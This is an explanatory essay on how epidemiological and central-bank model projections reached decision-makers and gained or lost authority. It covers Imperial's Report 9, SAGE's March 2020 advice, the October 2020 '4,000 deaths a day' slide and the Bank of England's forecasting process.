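# How model projections gained and lost authority in pandemic and central bank decisions, and what follows for AI scenarios

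## How a model's numbers reach the people who decide

Governments and central banks use models to estimate what will happen, such as how many people a virus will put in hospital next month or what inflation will be in two years. A model is a set of equations, usually run on a computer, that turns inputs (how fast infections are growing, how households respond to higher interest rates) into outputs (hospital admissions, a rate of inflation). Ministers drew on epidemiologists' models when deciding on restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic, and central bankers draw on economists' models when setting interest rates. Governments now also commission and read scenarios about artificial intelligence.

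A model's numbers pass through several people before they reach a decision-maker, and their meaning can change in the process. A modeller may estimate what would happen if nobody changed their behaviour, and a minister may think the estimate shows what will happen. Readers need a few terms to follow such changes, though officials and modellers use these terms inconsistently.

### The terms, with an invented example

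Suppose that a region has 1,000 COVID patients in hospital today and its health minister wants to know how many beds it will need in six weeks. (All the bed numbers are made up.)

The answer depends on two quantities. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects. The epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. The doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. If each infection leads to the next a week later and R is 1.4, infections grow by 40% a week and roughly double in two weeks, since 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96. If bed numbers grow at the same rate, 1,000 beds become 2,000 after two weeks, 4,000 after four and 8,000 after six.

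That 8,000 is a projection, the number a model gives for one scenario. A scenario is a set of stated conditions and what would follow from them. Here the condition is that growth continues as now. In another scenario, the government might halve R to 0.7 tomorrow. If patients reach hospital two weeks after infection, the number of beds in use would still double to 2,000, then fall by 30% a week to about 480 in week six. The two figures do not contradict each other, and the modeller need not expect either. A forecast is what someone expects to happen. If the modeller thinks fear will keep people at home, and so tells the minister to expect 3,000, anyone can check that forecast against the number of beds in use six weeks later.

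A conditioning assumption is anything the modeller holds fixed to get the number, such as an R of 1.4 or the current length of hospital stays.

For a reasonable worst-case scenario, the modeller might assume that the number of beds needed doubles every ten and a half days, rising from 1,000 to 16,000 in six weeks. A hospital manager could sensibly order oxygen for 16,000 patients while thinking 3,000 more likely. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines such scenarios as the worst plausible version of a risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. In its pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill. The government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) describes these scenarios as "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, her report as chair of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, also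 includes the condition that nobody takes any countermeasures.

Suppose the minister does impose restrictions, and six weeks later patients fill 480 beds. The claim that the restrictions saved 7,520 beds relies on a counterfactual, a course of events that did not happen. The figure of 8,000 beds comes from a model's reconstruction of those events, not from a count. If frightened people would have stayed at home anyway, the saving was smaller.

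The example also shows why projections are hard to check. Once the minister acts on the 8,000, the conditions behind it stop holding, and if the outcome differs, the modeller can reply that the number was never a forecast. That is often correct, but the modeller could say the same about a bad model.

Ministers could understandably confuse projections with forecasts, because modellers and economists used the terms inconsistently. At the end of October 2020 SPI-M-O, the modelling group that advised the UK government, published six-week projections of hospital admissions in England. *Medium-term projections and model descriptions* (SPI-M-O, 2020) said that these "are not forecasts or predictions" and left out any future change in policy or behaviour. A slide from the same round (SPI-M-O, 2020) showed the projection beside two scenarios in which R dropped to 0.6 in early November, the most optimistic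 case the group thought plausible. Yet the paper that explained how the group combined its models had "forecast intervals" in its title. The UK government's *Chapter 5*, an official account of pandemic modelling written for future chief advisers, states that "Modelling is not forecasting" but also lists "short-term forecasts" among the modellers' standard products. Economists use yet another term. In his review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024), a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, calls a projection a "conditional forecast".

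### What the printed interval leaves out

Modellers rarely give a single number. They might tell the minister 8,000 beds, with a range of 6,200 to 11,300. They usually get the range by running the model many times with different input values that all fit the data. If the data are consistent with a doubling time anywhere between 12 and 16 days, six weeks of growth gives 11,300 beds at 12 days and 6,200 at 16. The range reflects parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the values put into the model.

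Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right form. Suppose people see the hospitals filling and cut their contacts without being told to, so that the number of beds needed levels off after three weeks at between about 2,500 and 3,400. That is far below the bottom of the projected range, even though the range for the doubling time was correct when the projection was made. No run of the model could have produced that outcome, because its equations hold behaviour constant. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist on the UK's modelling group, told Hallett's inquiry that models are "relatively crude tools", and she noted in her report that they typically hold behaviour constant except for the effect of official measures.

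Running several models helps. From about May 2020 SPI-M-O estimated R by statistically combining at least three models, and often more than ten. But models can share a mistake. At least four of the six models behind the October 2020 projections divided the population into the same basic stages (susceptible, exposed, infectious, recovered), and all six projected what would happen if current trends continued. SPI-M-O warned that the models' projections diverged beyond two weeks, and attributed this to differences in the data each group used and small differences in estimated growth. The disagreement therefore came largely from the models' inputs. An interval can account for more kinds of error if forecasters base its width on their own past errors, which include errors from models with the wrong form. The Bank of England did this for its fan charts (a central forecast inside widening bands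 of probability).

### The pandemic chain

In the UK, the process usually started with a question, although modellers also brought work that nobody had asked for. At first, most questions came from the secretariat of COBR, the government's emergency committee, and from May 2020 most came from a COVID-19 taskforce in the Cabinet Office. Groups at Imperial College London, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, Warwick and other universities ran their own models, then met at SPI-M-O to compare results, challenge one another and agree a joint position.

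SPI-M-O reported to SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, where experts in other fields such as virology, medicine and behavioural science considered the modelling alongside their own evidence. SAGE's secretariat wrote minutes in the form of a consensus statement. Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, co-chaired SAGE and signed off the minutes. Officials circulated the minutes across government, and Vallance and Whitty briefed the Prime Minister and other ministers in person. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, thought reaching consensus added two days at most.

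A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) described SAGE's job as distilling scientific knowledge for ministers to weigh with everything else before deciding. The scientists mostly could not see how ministers weighed it, because Vallance and Whitty did not report government discussions back to SAGE. Between March and May 2020, even Vallance found it unclear how the advice was reaching some ministerial groups.

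Some modelling work did not go through every stage. On 31 October 2020 Vallance presented long-term winter scenarios to the public. The paper explaining them, SPI-M-O's *Preparatory analysis long term scenarios* (2020), never went to SAGE and came out four weeks after the presentation.

The government has since made minor changes to this chain but kept it in place. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026) recommends two Cabinet committees in a crisis, one for strategy and one for operations, and repeats guidance that SAGE's papers and minutes will be published "as and when appropriate".

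### The central bank chain

At a central bank, the people who make the decisions are also responsible for the forecast. The nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) set the interest rate to keep inflation close to 2%, and every quarter they publish a three-year forecast of inflation, growth and unemployment. Bernanke spent three weeks at the Bank before the November 2023 decision and describes the steps leading up to it.

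Staff start updating the previous forecast five or six weeks before the decision, when new national accounts come out. They first forecast the current and next quarters, mostly from data in hand, and then build the medium-term forecast from the previous one. In the second or third week, MPC members review the provisional forecast with them and ask for changes or more analysis. After several more meetings, the committee signs off the forecast and the accompanying text in the week before the decision. It deliberates on a Friday and the following Tuesday, votes on the Wednesday and publishes everything on the Thursday.

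It is hard to say how much of the published number comes from a model. By the time of the review, staff had stopped using the Bank's official benchmark model, COMPASS, to predict the effects of interest rate changes, and relied on a collection of other models and a good deal of judgement. These judgements accumulate from one forecast round to the next. For example, committee members had come to believe that inflation was feeding into wages more strongly and for longer than the models predicted, so they changed the forecast.

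The conditioning assumptions for the MPC's main forecast come from outside the committee. Interest rates come from financial markets, energy prices from futures contracts, and tax and spending from the government's latest announcements. The forecast is therefore a projection, in the terms used above, and the MPC can publish it even if its members do not expect to follow the interest rate path it assumes.

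### Where the uncertainty drops out

Problems can start with the questions officials ask, before anyone runs a model. Early in the pandemic, officials asked SPI-M-O to predict the future, and Vallance said that the government's questions were often more detailed than the evidence could support.

The written record lost the most information at SAGE, where minutes only occasionally graded how certain the advice was and left out minority views. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, argued that a single agreed view steers ministers down a particular route. Whitty replied that he and Vallance conveyed the range of opinion when they briefed ministers, but Hallett points out that this helped only those who were in the room or saw a note of the meeting. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, defended consensus, arguing that a prime minister given several opinions would just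 ask which expert to believe, and one person's view would win.

Van-Tam gave a good argument against sending ministers a bundle of rival opinions, but it does not count against marking an agreed opinion "low confidence". Hallett judged consensus effective on balance and still wanted future minutes to state the group's confidence and explain what drives the uncertainty. Whitty agreed that SAGE should have done this from the start.

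Finally, the people who decide have to understand the numbers. Hallett found that ministers failed to grasp the difference between forecasts and scenarios. Vallance wrote in his diary in July 2020 that Boris Johnson, the Prime Minister, "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Someone who cannot picture doubling will have trouble understanding the range around a projection as well as its central figure, because they will not see why a four-day difference in the doubling time nearly doubles the number of beds needed.

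At the Bank of England, the weak point is how the Monetary Policy Committee signs off its forecast. Each member votes on interest rates and answers for that vote individually, but Bernanke found no formal way to dissent from the forecast. The committee combines nine members' outlooks into one forecast, and a member who disagrees with it has to explain why in a speech or before Parliament.

### Gaining and losing authority

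The authority of a model output is the weight it carries in a decision. Officials can show it by citing the number as their reason, as when the minister closes restaurants "because we would need 8,000 beds". They can choose options around it, so that every plan they consider is meant to stay under 4,000. Or they can turn it into a planning figure, like the manager's oxygen for 16,000 or the risk register's half of the population. The projections of March 2020, before the first UK lockdown, are the best-known case. Citing science in general is a much weaker sign. UK ministers used some version of "following the science" at 15 of 30 press conferences that spring, but the phrase does not show which number mattered, or whether any did.

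A number loses authority when its makers correct it, when officials ignore or replace it, or when people mock it. The loss can be quiet, as with COMPASS, which kept its official title long after staff had moved much of its work elsewhere. It can also be unfair, as when a columnist prints the projected 8,000 beside the actual 480 and leaves out the restrictions imposed in between. A number can have authority without being accurate, or be accurate without having authority. After several years of large forecast errors, Taylor (2026), an MPC member, argued in the speech *Central reservations* that the central forecast will remain central to the committee's work.

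### What the evidence can show

Official records and inquiries show which paper contained a number, on what date, and who cited it afterwards. They are much weaker evidence of whether the number changed anyone's mind, since a minister may quote a figure to support a decision already made. SAGE's minutes also can't show dissent that the minute-takers left out.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes tests their accuracy and their calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, intervals meant to contain the outcome nine times in ten should do so. The Bank of England now publishes such reviews of its own record, including its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). Projections are harder to score because comparing them with outcomes is fair only where the conditions they assumed roughly held. Even a perfect score doesn't show whether anyone took the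 numbers into account.

Researchers and inquiries use testimony, which can reveal things that minutes would not record. Edmunds told the inquiry that SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdowns in detail because it was not clear that such measures were politically acceptable. If so, politics influenced what was modelled before the results could influence policy. But witnesses have reputations to protect and know how events turned out, so notes written on the day, like Vallance's, deserve more trust than recollections years later.

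In experiments, researchers can isolate a cause by showing one randomly chosen group a number alone and another group the same number with its uncertainty interval, then comparing what the two groups believe or choose. These experiments are less realistic than actual policymaking, because a volunteer answering a survey question about hospital beds does not have to decide whether to close restaurants.

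## The record of March 2020: projections that helped bring in lockdowns

### Where the modellers' standing came from

Epidemiologists had been modelling outbreaks for British ministers for almost twenty years before COVID-19. In 2001 foot-and-mouth disease spread through British livestock, and for about a month the agriculture ministry handled both the response and the science alone. David King, then Government Chief Scientific Adviser, brought in an emergency group of about 15 people that included university scientists. One was Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, who describes the episode in his *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023) on the UK's pandemic preparedness. He says modelling "played a central role" in the response, though he was one of the modellers and so not a neutral judge. Ferguson, Matt Keeling and Mark Woolhouse all modelled foot-and-mouth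 and later advised on COVID-19 through SPI-M-O.

From 2005 Ferguson sat on a group that advised the Department of Health on pandemic flu. The group's work informed the purchase of 14.6 million courses of the antiviral drug Tamiflu, enough to treat a quarter of the population. He was also simulating flu pandemics with a computer program that his team adapted for COVID-19 in 2020.

Swine flu in 2009 was the first pandemic in which SAGE and SPI-M-O worked much as they would in 2020, and the figures available for planning turned out far too high. The main unknown was the infection fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die. Modellers could set an upper limit on it within a month but had no reliable estimate until August. When officials had to order vaccines and decide how to use antivirals, the upper limit was about 0.1%, ten times the final estimate of about 0.01%.

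Critics attacked the spending on vaccines and antivirals. Ferguson replies, fairly, that the estimates were still uncertain when ministers had to place orders. He had worried that such a mild pandemic would make the government lose interest in preparing for the next one, but a lethal flu pandemic stayed at the top of the National Risk Register and the modellers kept their role.

The flu plans had a large gap, however. Planners aimed to slow a pandemic while society carried on as normally as possible. Ferguson cannot recall any discussion before 2020 of holding R below 1 for many months across a whole country. The plans also did not aim to keep patient numbers within the capacity of the National Health Service (NHS), and planners assumed, sometimes without saying so, that doctors would ration treatment.

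### What Report 9 contained

Imperial published its best-known projections in Report 9 at 5pm on 16 March 2020. The paper, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), compared what might happen in Great Britain and the United States under different policies.

The team used an individual-based simulation, which tracks every member of an artificial population. Each simulated person lives in a household, and many go to a school or workplace. The team placed these people using census data and figures on population density, class sizes and commuting. Infection passes between people at home, at school or work, and in the wider community, with about a third of infections occurring in each setting.

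The main inputs came from early data on the epidemic in China. In the central case each infected person infected 2.4 others, and the team also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. On average, people passed on the virus 6.5 days after catching it. Of all infected people, 4.4% went to hospital and 0.9% died. The team assumed that 30% of hospital patients would need intensive care and that half of those would die.

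They then ran three kinds of scenario. In the first, nobody responded to the virus. In the second, mitigation, people with symptoms and their households stayed at home and the over-70s cut their contacts, to slow the epidemic while immunity built up. In the third, suppression, the whole population cut its contacts to push R below 1, and the strictest version also closed schools and universities. Because infections would return once people relaxed, the team simulated two years in which the government switched distancing and school closure on and off according to the number of new intensive-care patients.

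| Scenario (R of 2.4) | Deaths, Great Britain | Deaths, US | Peak need for intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response at all | 510,000 | 2.2 million | Over 30 times capacity |
| Best mitigation policy | About 250,000 | 1.1 to 1.2 million | At least 8 times capacity |
| Suppression with all measures, over two years | 8,700 to 39,000, depending on when measures start | No total given | Within British capacity of about 5,000 beds |

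The projection of 510,000 deaths is easy to check by hand. Great Britain has about 65 million people. If 81% of them catch the virus, as in the simulation, and 0.9% of those die, the result is about 475,000 deaths. Critics complained that Imperial took a month to release its computer code, but the projected death toll did not depend much on the code. Ferguson's team later got almost the same results from a much simpler model, and modellers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine got very similar ones from their own. The simulation was more useful for comparing measures such as household quarantine and school closure.

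The projection of 510,000 deaths was for a scenario that the team called "unlikely", since people would probably change their behaviour in a lethal epidemic even without orders. But the wording did not help readers see this. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they "would predict" 510,000 deaths in an unmitigated epidemic. In Imperial College London's press release, *COVID-19*, Ferguson called the results "concrete estimates of the scale of the threat".

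The team was frank about its uncertainty in words but put much less of it into numbers. It warned of "very large uncertainties" about transmission, the effect of each policy and how far people would protect themselves, and said it was "not at all certain" that suppression would work in the long term. The report showed that increasing R from 2.0 to 2.6 raised projected deaths from 410,000 to 550,000 if nothing was done. However, the team's 95% range for the share of infected people who die was 0.4% to 1.4%. Deaths rise in proportion to that share, so the range for deaths should have been roughly 230,000 to 790,000. The team never printed that range, and Ferguson has since conceded that they could have pointed out the scaling.

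The intensive-care result was much more robust. If the virus had been only a third as severe, the best mitigation policy would still have needed nearly three times the available beds. The team overestimated both the share of infected people who would go to hospital, which was closer to 3% than 4.4% in the first wave, and the time patients would spend in intensive care. Correcting either error would not have made mitigation manageable.

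In the strictest package that Report 9 modelled, people cut their contacts outside home, school and work by 75% and their workplace contacts by 25%, but were not ordered to stay at home. Ferguson (2023), in a longer *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* about the pandemic itself, says this package was closer to what the Prime Minister announced between 16 and 20 March than to the lockdown of 23 March.

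### Three weeks in March

On 25 February, Imperial showed SAGE modelling of several combinations of measures, including strict ones that could push R below 1. Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer, objected that the strict measures might only delay the epidemic until winter, when hospitals are busiest. So for the next two weeks, SAGE asked for modelling of policies that would flatten the peak without causing a second one.

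On 2 March, SPI-M-O told SAGE in its *Consensus Statement on 2019 Novel Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020) that sustained transmission in the UK was "highly likely". SAGE discussed the statement at its meeting the next day, but the government did not publish it until 20 March (SPI-M-O, 2020). At the same meeting, the Imperial and London School teams separately presented projections for mitigation, with similar results. A summary paper warned that in the reasonable worst case, demand for beds would "still greatly exceed supply" whatever mitigation achieved.

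SAGE had the central finding of Report 9 thirteen days before the public did. But its minutes recorded that the share of infected people who died would probably be lower than in the reasonable worst case. Ferguson disagreed. His team's central estimate for the UK was 0.9%, close to the 1% in SAGE's worst case. He thinks the label "reasonable worst case" may have led officials to believe that such an outcome was unlikely.

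On 5 March SAGE acknowledged for the first time that the virus was spreading within the UK, but its summary said there were "no scientific grounds to move away from containment efforts", which meant testing travellers and tracing their contacts. Ferguson did not agree with that conclusion either.

Steven Riley worked in Ferguson's research centre and told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he had belonged to SPI-M before the pandemic. He broke with mitigation more openly, calling for suppression in a paper of 9 March. He argued that once a lethal virus had overwhelmed the hospitals, frightened people would cut their contacts anyway. The epidemic would then last up to 18 months instead of ending quickly, and between 400,000 and 1.7 million people would die. He also assumed that infected people would be four to five times as likely to die once hospitals were full.

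Riley's model included the two things that Report 9 left out, changes in behaviour and the effect of full hospitals on deaths. Ferguson thought Riley's assumptions were hard to defend in detail and that past epidemics did not support the idea of such a long epidemic. He later pointed to Bulgaria, where the virus killed 0.25% of the population in two months at the end of 2020 without the epidemic slowing in the way Riley had described. Ferguson and Riley also disagreed about whether scientists should recommend policies at all. SPI-M-O discussed Riley's paper on 11 March, and it reached SAGE on 16 March, by which time Riley was also a co-author of Report 9.

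On 10 March Ferguson asked the Downing Street officials at SAGE if they knew what an epidemic with 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. That evening he emailed the Downing Street adviser Ben Warner that mitigation would be a rational choice if the Prime Minister and Cabinet understood that such an epidemic was likely and still wanted to go ahead. He even thought that shutdowns might do more harm than the virus. In his view, the worst outcome would be to start mitigation, find the deaths unacceptable and change course in the middle of a crisis.

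SAGE's meeting on 13 March was sometimes heated. Ferguson asked the NHS England representatives whether hospitals could cope with any of the mitigation scenarios, even with extra beds. They said no, which they had said informally before but never on the record at SAGE. John Edmunds of the London School tried to introduce a paper on repeated lockdowns, a policy that modellers had been slow to study. That day SAGE advised that whole households should isolate if one member had symptoms, but also recorded a unanimous view that completely suppressing the virus would lead to a second peak.

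On 14 March officials asked Imperial to make simple slides comparing hospital demand under mitigation and suppression for Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. Ferguson believes ministers saw the slides the next morning. On 16 March SAGE advised much tougher measures, the government announced new restrictions, and Imperial published Report 9. Two days later the government said England's schools would close. On 23 March SAGE concluded that the epidemic was growing faster than expected, and that evening Boris Johnson announced the lockdown.

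### Five days or three

The growth rate was one of the main things SAGE's advisers got wrong. Over 14 days, cases grow about 7-fold if they double every five days and about 25-fold if they double every three. A hospital with 10 patients today would have about 70 two weeks later in the first case and about 250 in the second.

A doubling time of three days was credible from early on. At the end of January Ferguson told another advisory committee that cases in China seemed to be doubling every three to four days. On 10 February SPI-M-O (2020) put the doubling time in Hubei, the Chinese province where the outbreak began, at three to five days, and SPI-M-O (2020) repeated the range a week later. But the statement of 2 March gave four to six days for the city of Wuhan, according to a summary by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, so the range no longer included three.

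Vallance remembered an even longer estimate of the doubling time. In July 2020 he told MPs that the advice changed when the doubling time turned out to be three days "instead of six or seven days" (quoted in the blog julesandjames, 2023).

| Doubling time | Growth in 14 days | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 25-fold | Fast end of SPI-M-O's range in February |
| 3.7 days | 14-fold | Fast end of Ferguson's later estimate |
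| 4.2 days | 10-fold | Slow end of his later estimate, and Report 9's central case |
| 5 days | 7-fold | Middle of SPI-M-O's range on 2 March |
| 6 days | 5-fold | Slow end of SPI-M-O's range on 2 March |

Report 9 assumed that infections arriving from abroad doubled every five days. This figure is easily mistaken for the doubling time of cases in the simulated British epidemic, which was 3.8 to 5 days, depending on R.

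Ferguson doesn't think three days was right either. The UK's case count rose from 319 on 9 March to 1,543 on 16 March, which implies doubling every 3.1 days. But laboratories also went from about 2,000 tests a day to more than 5,000 within a week, so some of the growth came from finding cases they would previously have missed. He later estimated a doubling time of 3.7 to 4.2 days from counts of new hospital patients, which are less affected by the amount of testing. By that estimate, anyone who assumed five days would have expected only 50% to 70% of the cases that built up over a fortnight.

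Thomas House, an epidemic modeller at the University of Manchester, complained to the inquiry of "multiple serious errors" in the estimates the government received. Ferguson (2023), in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, took this to be partly about the doubling time and answered that his later estimate lay within Report 9's range, but that estimate, 3.7 days, is just outside it. He now puts R for March 2020 at 2.8 to 3, above the highest value in the report. With R that high, only the strictest package would have brought it below 1.

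The undercount of cases was a bigger problem than the error in the growth rate. On 11 March the detailed data available to modellers listed 16 hospital patients with no link to travel. Even doubling every three days, that number would have reached only about 160 by 21 March, but the NHS counted 2,156. Ferguson concludes that the earlier data had missed more than 90% of hospital patients, and that the epidemic was about two weeks further along than those data implied. Even with the right doubling time, modellers would have started from a number that was far too low.

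### Did Report 9 bring in the lockdown?

The government tightened its policy on the day Imperial published its report, which suggests but does not prove that the report prompted the change. Ferguson and colleagues called suppression "the only viable strategy at the current time" and wrote that their results had informed policymaking in recent weeks. Azra Ghani, a co-author, told journalists that evening that the team had expected herd immunity to build up, and BuzzFeed quoted her as adding, "We now realise it's not possible to cope with that".

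But SAGE already had the main result. The team said it had reached its conclusion "in the last few days" because it had doubled its estimate of how many hospital patients would need intensive care and because the NHS had become more certain about its limits. The doubled estimate cannot explain much, since even with half as many patients in intensive care, the best mitigation policy would have needed four times the available beds.

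The NHS's answer on 13 March and a change in the government's aim probably mattered more. Ferguson explains that "viable" meant meeting the government's goal, by then explicit, of not overwhelming the NHS. If ministers had accepted rationing, as the old flu plans did, the same projections would not have ruled out mitigation. The conclusion that suppression was the "only viable strategy" therefore depended on a political judgement that modelling could not settle. Ferguson thinks SAGE might have reached that conclusion a little sooner if it had been told the goal at the outset.

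New data seem to have been decisive in the final week before lockdown. From 16 March Imperial received daily counts of COVID patients from NHS hospitals. In its *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) of 20 March, SPI-M-O said that London would very likely run out of intensive-care beds by the end of the month, even if the government acted that day. It also said it could not meaningfully model the effect of further measures, because of "huge uncertainty" about the epidemic and the effect of existing measures. Ministers therefore locked the country down with a short-term forecast for London's hospitals but no usable projection of what the lockdown would achieve. Ferguson believes the forecast was pivotal, though he was not in the room when ministers decided.

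Ferguson says that, for the UK, the decision had in substance been made the day before Report 9 was published. He has good reason to play down the report, because many people blame him for the lockdown. Still, his account fits the dated SAGE papers, and Vallance also told MPs that the advice changed because of what the data implied about the epidemic's growth. Imperial's modelling probably had real authority in private, above all through the slides of 14 March, while the published report mainly explained to the public a change that was already under way.

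Ministers also had no economic estimate to weigh against the epidemiologists' projection of deaths. The Treasury had no ready-made model of how a pandemic would affect the economy, and Hallett reports that it produced no estimate of how much a lockdown would reduce jobs or output. Its chief economic adviser said there were too many unknowns for a reliable prediction. That may well be true, but epidemiologists had published a figure despite very large unknowns of their own.

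After the lockdown began, many people lost track of what the 510,000 projection had assumed. Ferguson told MPs in late March that, with the restrictions in place and more hospital capacity, UK deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000. The two figures described different policies, so he had not "backtracked", despite the claims that the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction (2020) looked into. The 20,000 figure still deserves criticism as a forecast, since about 40,800 people had died by July.

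### The White House and Sweden

In the United States, officials presented the projections to the public themselves. On 16 March the White House asked Americans to avoid gatherings for 15 days. On 29 March President Trump extended the guidance to the end of April, citing a projection of 2.2 million deaths if the country did nothing, the same number as in Report 9. Two days later Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response, showed a slide with projections of 1.5 to 2.2 million deaths without intervention and 100,000 to 240,000 with it.

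This met the test of authority better than anything British ministers said in public that month, because the President gave a particular number as his reason. The slide also showed both conditions side by side, so viewers could see that the larger figure depended on doing nothing. But the White House did not publish the calculations behind the lower range or say how likely deaths were to fall within it. The 2.2 million figure also gave Trump a very forgiving benchmark, since almost any outcome would look like success beside it. He said that holding deaths to between 100,000 and 200,000 would mean the country had done a good job.

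Sweden had access to similar projections and did not lock down. It closed secondary schools, kept schools for younger children open and relied mostly on voluntary distancing. Critics of lockdowns often cite Sweden as proof that Report 9 was wrong. Johan Giesecke, a former Swedish state epidemiologist who had long sat on the advisory board of Ferguson's centre, publicly attacked the report in the spring of 2020.

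Ferguson replies that Sweden suppressed the virus too. People there cut their contacts enough to bring R below 1, and the first antibody surveys found that less than 10% of the population had immunity after the first wave. So he thinks Sweden should be compared with the suppression scenario, not with the do-nothing or mitigation projections. He also rejects the common claim that researchers at Uppsala University used "the Imperial model" for their Swedish projections.

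This is a good defence of the projections, though it comes from their author. It is a weaker defence of anyone who used them to argue that Britain needed a legal lockdown, because Report 9 did not discuss whether measures had to be compulsory. If Swedes brought R below 1 mostly by choice, the case for suppression does not settle what the law should require. But Sweden's experience does not prove that voluntary measures would have been enough in Britain, where the epidemic was much further along than anyone had realised and London was weeks from running out of intensive-care beds. Hallett's inquiry found that earlier voluntary steps might have avoided a lockdown altogether, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, which also reports her estimate that the final week's delay led to 23,000 more deaths in England.

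### "Following the science"

British ministers rarely named a model when they explained their decisions. Instead, at half of that spring's press conferences, they said in some form that they were "following the science".

One complaint was that the phrase suggested scientists had made the decisions, when ministers also had to weigh the economy, politics and what was practical. Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, called it "very damaging" and thought ministers used it to protect themselves when their decisions were unpopular. Whitty called it potentially misleading. Angela McLean, who co-chaired SPI-M-O from late March, also blamed the staging of the press conferences, where scientific advisers stood beside ministers but nobody represented any other kind of evidence.

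The phrase also implied that scientists had one settled view, but on 9 March two modellers at the same university disagreed about mitigation, and the official doubling time changed within weeks. When the policy changed on 16 March, people who had heard that the earlier policy also followed the science could reasonably wonder what in the science had changed. They had no way to check, because the government did not release its first batch of SAGE papers until 20 March, or the minutes until the end of May.

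Some of those who used the phrase defend it. Robin Swann, then Northern Ireland's health minister, says scientists offered advice and politicians considered it before deciding, so nobody handed over responsibility. Jason Leitch, Scotland's national clinical director, told the inquiry the phrase was simply true. Arlene Foster, who led the Northern Ireland Executive, called it "something of a comfort blanket for society in general", a way to reassure people that the government was acting rationally. Vallance thinks ministers probably wanted to show that they were listening, but he regrets the wording because it conflated the advice with the policy.

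Swann is right that politicians made the decisions, but listeners would not have known that from the phrase "following the science". Johnson told the inquiry that after a conversation with Whitty on 28 February he could see the phrase's limits, since many of the choices were moral and political ones that only elected politicians could make. Yet his government repeated it for the next two months. Hallett concluded that it obscured ministers' accountability and might have contributed to the abuse that scientists received. She prefers "informed by the science", which is roughly how Welsh ministers described their decisions, though she admits that this still leaves out everything else ministers had to weigh.

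## The record of October 2020 to 2026: projections that lost credit

In the spring of 2020 British ministers cited "the science" far more often than any particular number. On 31 October the government showed modellers' charts on television. Critics soon compared the charts with published death counts, and the modellers' standing suffered. Their Omicron scenarios drew similar criticism in December 2021, and in 2026 the statistics regulator criticised the public inquiry for overstating what a model had shown.

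### The 4,000-a-day slide

In early October 2020 four modelling groups drew up scenarios for the coming winter, to help officials set a new reasonable worst-case scenario for planning. All four assumed that R would be between 1.3 and 1.5, perhaps rising by 10% during the winter, and that neither policy nor behaviour would change. Patrick Vallance told MPs on 3 November that SAGE had an agreed view of only the next six weeks (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks*, 2020). Each winter curve was therefore one group's own work.

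Vallance had shown the curves at the briefing where Boris Johnson announced England's second lockdown. The highest, from Public Health England and the University of Cambridge, rose above 4,000 deaths a day. The UK government's (2020) slides date the curves to the week of 9 October and label them in capitals as scenarios, "not predictions or forecasts". Vallance also showed the agreed six-week projections of hospital admissions and deaths. An NHS chart based on them projected that the number of COVID patients would pass the spring peak around 20 November and that even the emergency extra beds would be full around 4 December.

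The new lockdown would soon make the curves impossible to check, but their first three weeks had already passed under roughly the conditions they assumed, apart from local restrictions that began in mid-October. Two days after the briefing, Howdon and Heneghan (2020), in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, used software to read the value of each group's curve for 1 November off the slide.

| Group | Deaths in England implied for 1 November |
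|---|---|
| Public Health England and Cambridge | About 1,000 |
| Imperial College London | 486 |
| London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine | 266 |
| Warwick | 234 |
| Observed | Just over 200 |

Carl Heneghan was a critic of government policy, and Johnson had invited him to a meeting with "dissenting scientists" that September. But the comparison is easy to repeat, and it shows that two of the groups were close while one was off by a factor of nearly five.

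The Cambridge group had already lowered its projection. Its weekly update of 12 October projected 588 deaths for 30 October. The update of 21 October projected 324 for 31 October, and a week later the group expected 241 on 5 November. The BBC's report *Covid: Regulator criticises data used to justify lockdown* noted that the advisers had not used the lower estimate, although it was available before the briefing. The values of R assumed in all four curves were also out of date. On 28 October SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2020) put R between 1.1 and 1.3, and the lowest value in the scenarios was 1.3.

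Theresa May, the former prime minister, asked whether ministers had chosen figures to support the policy, and abstained when MPs approved the lockdown on 4 November. In a House of Lords debate on 9 November, Lord Lamont said the graph "should never have been shown", and pointed out that Brazil, with three times the population, had fewer than 4,000 deaths a day. The statistician David Spiegelhalter called the affair "really unfortunate", although he thought the epidemic warranted radical action.

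The Office for Statistics Regulation, which polices how public bodies use official figures, had a narrower complaint. Its *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* pointed out that the government had published its sources three days after the slides. Johnson had also referred to the reasonable worst-case scenario without the government releasing its data or assumptions. On 5 November the regulator's head, Ed Humpherson, wrote to Vallance asking governments to publish sources alongside any briefing, to release a model's outputs, methods and key assumptions whenever they cite it, and to publish the data behind important decisions (Humpherson, 2020).

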